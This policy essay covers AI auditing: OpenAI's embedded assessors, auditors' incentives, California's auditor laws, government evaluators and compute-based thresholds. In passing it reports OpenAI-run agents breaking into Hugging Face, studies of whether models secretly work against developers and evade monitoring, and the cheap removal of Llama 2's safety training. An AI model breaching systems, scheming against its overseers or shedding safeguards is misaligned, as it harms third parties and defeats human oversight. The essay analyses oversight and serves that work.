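A private auditor gets its powers from a contract with the developer. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The promise followed alarm in the field over details of an attack in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16 the company named four organisations as its first "embedded assessors".

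ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the firms' tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of a model.

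The assessors have a lot of access to OpenAI's models but much less to its staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them. OpenAI also redacts confidential information before assessors publish.

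These limits matter most for claims about conduct. An assessor checking whether tests were run carelessly would learn more from a team's messages than from the model's weights.

Six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed an AI accord with the Trump administration. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

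### What a damaging report costs the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could take its business to a more compliant one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market of AI auditors would also favor lenient ones. The rating agencies had government certification, as AI auditors would, but the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl adds that someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections, while some buyers of AI might accept a lenient auditor because they would bear only part of the harm.

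Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what this led them to avoid saying (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

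The pressure can be put in the same form as the earlier condition for compliance. Let L be the value to an auditor of its future work with a developer, and d the amount by which a damaging report raises the chance of losing that work. Let s be the chance that a problem the auditor kept quiet about later comes to light, and P what the auditor then loses. Candour pays if

s × P ≥ d × L.

If an auditor has $10 million of future work at stake, and a damaging report makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose that work, reporting candidly costs it an expected $2 million. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. Even if a weak audit were certain to be exposed, a loss of that size would not make candour the more profitable choice. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the loss would have to be $20 million. Damage to an auditor's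 reputation can cause a loss that large, and Scholl mentions that Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after it had audited Enron. But Enron's collapse was public, and a weak AI audit may never come to light if no disaster follows.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, one of several proposed reforms. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The think tank's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Pooled money would make auditors less dependent on any one client's fees, but it would not give them access. They would still have the fear of losing access that Saurous and Bauer-Kahan both described.

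In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Having several auditors works well for capability claims, as long as a tester who succeeds can publish the result. It works less well for judgements, because if five auditors disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate, the company can quote the most favourable one. Editorial control therefore matters more than the number of auditors.

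A state that assigned auditors to developers and gave the auditors a legal right of entry could bring d close to zero. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the auditors' reason to compete by inventing better tests. He has a point, but an agency could assign work based on performance instead. It could give candidates models with planted flaws, as researchers have done to study auditing teams, and send more work to the candidates who found the most. Planted flaws are an imperfect guide to natural ones, but auditors wouldn't have to please a client to do well on the test.

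### California's two auditor laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria and decide how it will suspend organizations for misconduct such as misrepresentation or a conflict of interest.

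Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation may still fear that an unfavourable report will lose it the next contract. Organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to include their findings about any company.

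SB 813 also states that no developer has to hire such an organisation, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer might still want an audit, because if someone sues over harm from its model, having had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody outside the registry may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry, or refer the case to the Attorney General. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also says auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from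 taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest does not mention this. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit.

Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws. He also convened four outside experts, whose advice went into the Government Operations Agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report recommends replacing the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that licensed organisations would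 turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give the state their unredacted findings.

Several recommendations would affect auditors' incentives. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, which raises P. Legislators should also consider having officials assign the evaluations, which lowers d. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who advocates the plan, reports that companies would have to prove their compliance, so gaps in the evidence would count against them. He also reports that they would have to disclose any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. SB 53's current definition excludes most harmless cases.

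None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed next year would take effect only in January 2028. He also thinks there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

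### Government evaluators

The US government's main AI testing body is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the president ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

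The centre had agreements with five developers by May 2026. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

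These agreements give the centre advantages that private testers often lack. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so refusals don't hide the models' capabilities. The centre can also test in classified settings, where officials can use information about weapons that they could not share with a private auditor. It can also keep its tests secret. With Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that should not have been in the models' training data. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

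The centre depends on developers' consent and politicians' goodwill, though it isn't funded by developers' fees. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report published by N+, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the office could alter or suppress findings, while others hope closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

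Without published results, outsiders can learn little from the count of 40 evaluations about how hard the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not yet released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The European Commission is in a stronger legal position because since August 2026 it has not needed developers' consent to evaluate their models. When it appoints outside experts to do this, it will recruit from the same small pool as everyone else.

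### Examiners who stay

American bank examiners have government powers and an insider's knowledge of the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long stationed examiners at the largest ones. They can read a bank's records and question its officers, and the bank cannot turn them away. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees based mainly on their size, so the agency doesn't lose a client over a harsh finding. Nuclear regulation works similarly. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities and have real-time access to monitoring data.

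An examiner who stays for months can see what happens between releases, hear about staff disputes, and notice when the work no longer follows a written procedure. This suits process rules, where the question is usually what the company did. None of the four laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU puts a permanent public examiner inside an AI developer. OpenAI's embedded assessors come closest, but the company sets their terms. In September, California was considering requiring independent third parties to work inside frontier companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

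Staffing such a scheme looks manageable because there are so few frontier developers. Placing ten examiners at each of the six companies in the federal accord would take 60 people. If each cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure that includes computing time and support), the total would be $30 million, which is three times CAISSI's budget but very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Finding 60 qualified people whom the developers would not immediately hire away would probably be harder than finding the money.

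Stationing examiners inside a company doesn't guarantee that its problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Bank examiners also have fixed rules to apply, such as minimum levels of capital, while an examiner at an AI company would mostly have the company's own framework, whose promises might be vague.

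### Knowing what to ask for

Resident examiners would help most with models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper explain why these are hard to oversee. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read company code or launch training runs. Users complain about released models, researchers test them and journalists write about them. Internal models get none of this scrutiny unless they cause trouble outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

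The regulator needs some information about a system before it can ask for evidence, but it may need to use its powers to get that information. Suppose a developer has a model in its laboratory that is far more capable than anything it sells. An official who can demand documents about any model won't ask about this one if she doesn't know it exists. She could demand documents on every model, but a large developer may have hundreds of versions, most of them brief experiments, and the company would decide which ones counted as models.

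Kwon and Casper found versions of this problem in all four legal frameworks they examined. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to investigate. The EU's code of practice requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market, but for internal systems the main document is the developer's general safety framework. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use but rely on undefined terms such as "extensively". New York's register identifies developers but not the systems they use internally.

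Staff can also retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, with no release to mark the change, so a quarterly summary may already be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, but someone still has to notice the change.

A regulator can learn about projects it doesn't know to ask about only if some information arrives without a request. Quarterly summaries provide some of this information. Employees can provide more because they know the names of the projects, and the California report recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former staff. The law could also require companies to list every model above a certain size that they use internally, though a company that wanted to hide a model could leave it off the list.

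A developer's total computing use is harder to falsify than its list of projects. The California report recommends that developers disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel such research unless the law defines it carefully, but relabelling does not change the total. If a developer's data centres did 100 units of work and its declared projects account for 70, the regulator knows to ask about the other 30, even if it didn't know about the model that used them.

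## Why regulators turn to inputs

A developer's computing use is hard to hide because it depends on things outsiders can count, such as chips, buildings and megawatts. Regulators in other fields have also turned to things they could count when they could not check a result. A regulator who cannot measure a harm can regulate the work that leads to it, and one who cannot judge the work can regulate the materials. Each of these substitutions usually makes the rule easier to check but less closely tied to the harm.

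### When a crude rule beats a precise one

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because a tax lets people carry on where the benefit exceeds the harm. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that governments often choose bans and fixed limits anyway because these are cheaper to enforce. One of its examples is the American "blue laws" that forbid selling alcohol on Sundays. If a state put an extra tax on Sunday sales, a shopkeeper could record a Sunday sale as a Saturday one, and an inspector would have to search the accounts to prove it. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can report that it is open.

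Their model has two kinds of firm. Each does harm t, but one kind gains B from its activity and the other gains only b, where B > t > b. Ideally, only the firms that gain B would operate. A tax equal to t achieves this, because the others would lose money and leave, while a ban closes every firm. An enforcer, who may be an official or an angry neighbour, gains A from each conviction. Proving a breach in court costs c. Discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K, but anyone can see a breach of the ban for nothing. The best rule then depends on A:

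- If A > K + c, enforcers pursue tax cheats, and the tax is best.
- If c < A < K + c, enforcers ignore the tax but would enforce a ban.
- If A < c, they enforce neither.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the firms gain 10, half gain 2, and each does harm of 7. If all of them operate, the average firm gains 6 and does harm of 7, a net loss of 1. A working tax leaves only the firms that gain 10, for a net benefit of 1.5 per firm across the whole industry. A ban gives a net benefit of zero. If A is 5, c is 2 and K is 4, pursuing a tax cheat costs 6 (c + K) and brings in only 5 (A), so nobody enforces the tax, every firm operates, and society loses 1 per firm. The ban costs only 2 to enforce, so it is enforced. It is therefore better than the unenforced tax, though worse than an enforced one. If a new method of inspection cut K to 2, pursuing a tax cheat would cost only 4, and the tax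 would again be the better rule.

A law that allowed only safe AI models would be precise, like the tax, but K would be enormous. A rule based on counting chips is closer to the ban, except that owning chips harms nobody, whereas a Sunday sale is what a blue law is meant to stop. An input rule therefore adds an error that Glaeser and Shleifer did not have to model, since it burdens harmless users who have many chips and misses dangerous ones who need only a few. They do warn that crude limits invite evasion. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

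### Effort follows the count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, identified another problem with relying on what is easy to measure. They considered a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In a case with one measured and one unmeasured task, an extra hour is equally burdensome on either, but the employer pays a bonus only for the measured one. A worker who cares only about pay therefore spends every hour on the measured task, and a larger bonus increases the work done on that task without increasing work on the other.

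Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. Most teachers care about more than their pay, so the effect is weaker in practice than in the model.

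A legal duty that begins at a certain amount of computing power gives developers a reason to stay below that amount, whether or not this makes their models safer. The regulator's staff also have a reason to favor what is measured. An agency that reports to its legislature how many chip shipments it inspected will tend to inspect shipments, even if reading safety cases would do more good. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI regulator, that would mean having different people count chips and judge safety arguments.

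### The missiles that satellites could count

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One, the Interim Agreement, capped launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. The United States could have 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Each country checked the other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with the other's checks or conceal anything to impede them (NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*).

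The agreement set no limit on warheads. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads and sent each to a different target, a technology called MIRV. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) quotes Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, who said satellites could not police MIRV because engineers could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile. An inspector would have to look inside, or use something like X-rays at close range, and Scoville doubted that either government would allow that.

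Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, estimated both countries' forces year by year. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine-based missiles gives these totals:

| End of year | Launchers, both countries | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3,760 | 4,028 | 2,005 |
| 1976 | 4,098 | 6,832 | 2,909 |
| 1980 | 4,034 | 7,040 | 6,912 |

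The number of launchers rose by 7 per cent in eight years, partly because the agreement let both sides finish some that were under construction. The number of warheads more than doubled. The OSD Historical Office concludes that the talks made the arms race worse. That is hard to prove, because the United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, before the agreement, and both countries might have built just as many warheads without it. But once the number of launchers was fixed, putting more warheads on each missile was an obvious way to keep expanding. Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, had predicted in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

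Warheads were left out partly because limits on them were hard to verify, but *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs, which they expected to last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974. Scoville and other critics had pointed out that MIRV flight tests were visible from outside, so a ban agreed before the tests were complete could have been policed. Harris observed in *Breakout -- Part I*, a declassified draft from the 1970s, that arms control negotiators are tempted to choose limits they can verify over limits that matter more. A government that says something is too hard to verify may also prefer not to limit it.

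Negotiators later found better things to count. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have limited each side to 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit, whatever its missile carried. In the START treaty of 1991, the two governments agreed to let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles, which Scoville had thought impossible. Inspectors could have counted warheads in 1972 if governments had let them in, so the verification gap narrowed mainly because governments granted access.

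### How aviation authorities certify software

Aviation authorities require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate this for software, as Butler and Finelli showed, so the authorities instead set how strictly the software's makers must work by how bad the consequences of a failure would be.

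The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its five levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must check 30 of them. Level D software must meet only 26. The engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and link both to tests. They must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement.

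Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. An inspector can check from the records that the engineers ran the tests.

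None of this measures how often the software will fail, and regulators accept it partly because airliners have a very good safety record. Checking a program against its requirements also can't reveal that the requirements are dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its specification required, but the specification let it act on a reading from a single sensor.

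AI safety laws borrow aviation's general approach of checking records of the developer's work. But no AI developer can trace a requirement to particular weights the way an aircraft engineer can trace one to lines of code. Regulators therefore learn less about the finished product from an AI developer's records, which makes it tempting to regulate the hardware instead.

### Can outsiders see AI development?

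Whether hardware is a good place to regulate depends on whether outsiders can find it. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, thinks AI gives inspectors almost nothing to look for. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the plants and account for the materials, although Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded it for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can still screen for dangerous sequences. AI, in his view, is harder still, because the chips are on general sale, the methods are published, and anyone with a copy of a model can send it around the world in seconds. He says that, from outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights,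 on rented computers looks the same as running a weather forecast.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

Computing power is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is published. It is also quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" was published in 2024, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of these chips used in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured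 most of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could make.

Present training sites are so large that they are hard to hide, which supports Sastry and colleagues. Their example of a large system was a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Eight of these chips draw about 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would need about 25 megawatts before cooling. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1,200 megawatts, nearly 50 times as much and roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

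Koonin's example is much smaller. Meta reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 2 model in 2023 took about 1.7 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 2,000 chips. A satellite would probably miss a cluster that size, but frontier developers use far more chips today. Even a developer who rents chips leaves a trace, because the cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they are using.

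Koonin's argument is stronger when it comes to what happens inside the building. A satellite photograph can't show whether a data centre is training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Sastry and colleagues concede this and add that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so someone with access would have to report how the owner uses the chips. Missile silos were easier to inspect because a silo has only one use.

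He is also right about small developers and copied models. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed about a hundredth of the computing power used for a model like GPT-4. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and changing a copy can take even fewer. Researchers used a single chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, which then answered most harmful requests. Counting chips won't find people who do this, and Sastry and colleagues don't expect it to. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules.

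Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who the regulator is worried about. Sastry and colleagues are right about leading companies and any government that wants to match them, since both need large numbers of advanced chips. Koonin is right about a terrorist group with a downloaded model. A rival government falls in between. It could not easily hide a site the size of Abilene, but it could refuse to explain the site's purpose, and no foreign inspector could force it to.

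Regulators also lose sight of developers over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, even as the most advanced models use more. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained on 100,000 chips, and the number needed fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), about 1,200 chips would be enough after four years. A rule based on chips would give the authorities those years to prepare, but it could not keep the ability rare.

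Koonin also has objections that even perfect detection would not answer. Countries tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome, and he expects AI to be too valuable to armies and hospitals for any government to hold back for long. He wants to shape AI development and prepare for its misuse because he thinks nobody can prevent it worldwide. Under his plan, developers in the United States would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence. The government would strengthen critical infrastructure, fund interpretability research and try to keep American developers in the lead. Internationally, he would seek only narrow agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons.

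Much of this agenda is compatible with counting chips. A government that wants records from every frontier developer first has to know who they are, and large chip purchases are a good clue. He models international agreements on the screening of DNA orders, which works because buyers have to go through a limited number of suppliers. The same is true of advanced chips, at least for developers who need a lot of them.

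### What chip controls are for

The official reasons for the American chip controls were about China's use of the technology and America's lead in it, rather than the difficulty of verifying AI models. When the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China was using such technology to build modern weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The restrictions would have made little sense as a response to unverifiable models, because American companies could still buy as many chips as they liked.

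Commercial motives matter too. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, a payment that doesn't reduce the chips' military usefulness. Glaeser and Shleifer mention a common explanation for quantity limits, that established firms support them to keep out competitors. This explains the position of some American AI developers, which benefit if Chinese rivals have fewer chips, better than that of Nvidia, which lost sales and opposed the controls. Anthropic, for example, has argued publicly for strict controls. Its commercial interests favour the same policy as its security arguments, though that doesn't show the arguments are insincere.

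The difficulty of verification does help explain the form of the controls. Earlier American rules depended heavily on who would use a product and whether the use was military. Officials found these facts very hard to establish in China, where government policy encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology. On the day it announced the chip controls, the Commerce Department set out penalties for foreign companies whose governments prevented American officials from checking where goods ended up. A customs officer can look up a chip's specifications but can't tell whether it will help design a missile. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, K is high for a rule about use and close to zero for a rule about the chip. Military and commercial rivalry gave the United States a reason to restrict China, and the difficulty of checking use pushed it towards restricting whole classes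 of chip.

Verification explains more about the computing thresholds in domestic safety laws, which apply to a government's own companies, but these thresholds have other advantages too. They spare small firms the paperwork, and a developer can estimate its computing use before it has a model to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, is the clearest sign that officials were using computing power as a proxy for danger. As Sastry and colleagues describe, the order required reports on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a biological weapon.

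## Training compute as a legal threshold

The laws of California, New York and Illinois still use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's revoked order. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

### Two ways to calculate it

The European Commission (2025) gives two formulas in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. One starts from the model's design:

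C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time, and P then covers only the active ones, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain in a study for the Commission's research centre.

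The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L,

where N is the number of chips, H their peak speed, U the share of that speed they actually achieve, and L the length of training in seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish, so U is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models.

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The design formula gives

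6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is close to the training compute of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would take about 64 days to do 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

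The example model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36 per cent of California's. In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass, which can be before training starts, and may try to rebut the presumption. In the three American states, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers have no presumption to rebut.

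### What goes into the total

The formulas for training compute are simple, but someone has to decide which computing counts as training. The EU generally counts all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. SB 53 counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not specify whether other computing counts.

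| Computing used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Roughly 1 per cent of the total for Llama 3.1's fine-tuning; about 20 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Not mentioned | Can exceed the training itself |
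| Generating synthetic data that is public | Exempt | Not mentioned | The same |
| Training a "teacher" model from which the new one learns | Exempt | Not mentioned | Can be many times the new model's total |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned | Varies; companies seldom publish it |

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can change the total most. Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, a third of the number needed to train on it. Suppose 5 trillion of the example's 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the developer generated them with a private model of the same size, keeping one sample in ten. The private model then generated 50 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10^25 operations. This raises the EU total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^25. If the developer had used public synthetic data of the same quality, the total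 would have stayed at 3.6 × 10^25, although the model would be just as capable.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is a more extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from the move. Counting the practice games makes the total more than 500 times larger. Developers of language models have begun to use similar methods, so the rule on generated data may come to matter more than the rule on training.

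Even experts who agree on the purpose of a threshold disagree about how to count compute. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, all ten count, for a total of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask how to count a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy. A total based on chip-hours includes the lost work, while one based on the tokens in the final run does not.

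The EU also treats further training differently depending on who does it. A developer must add the compute from its own later training to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's would use far less than that, even though it can change a model's capabilities.

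### Who checks the figure

In practice, the developer calculates its own training compute. Its notification to the Commission must state the figure to two significant digits and describe the method. The developer must also believe, in its best judgement, that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish the figure.

A regulator with access to the developer's records could check the training compute figure fairly well. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report the results of both formulas, because a developer giving a false total would then have to keep its account of the model's design, data, chips and dates consistent. For 23 models with enough published information, the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A much larger difference would justify asking for chip logs. Cloud companies also keep records of how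 much computing their customers use, but Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand them.

Outsiders have less information from which to estimate training compute. If they know the number of chips and the length of training but not the utilisation, the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent leaves a threefold uncertainty. Epoch AI has also estimated some models' training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best evidence was comments from Anthropic suggesting that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which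 Epoch AI inferred a total of between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26.

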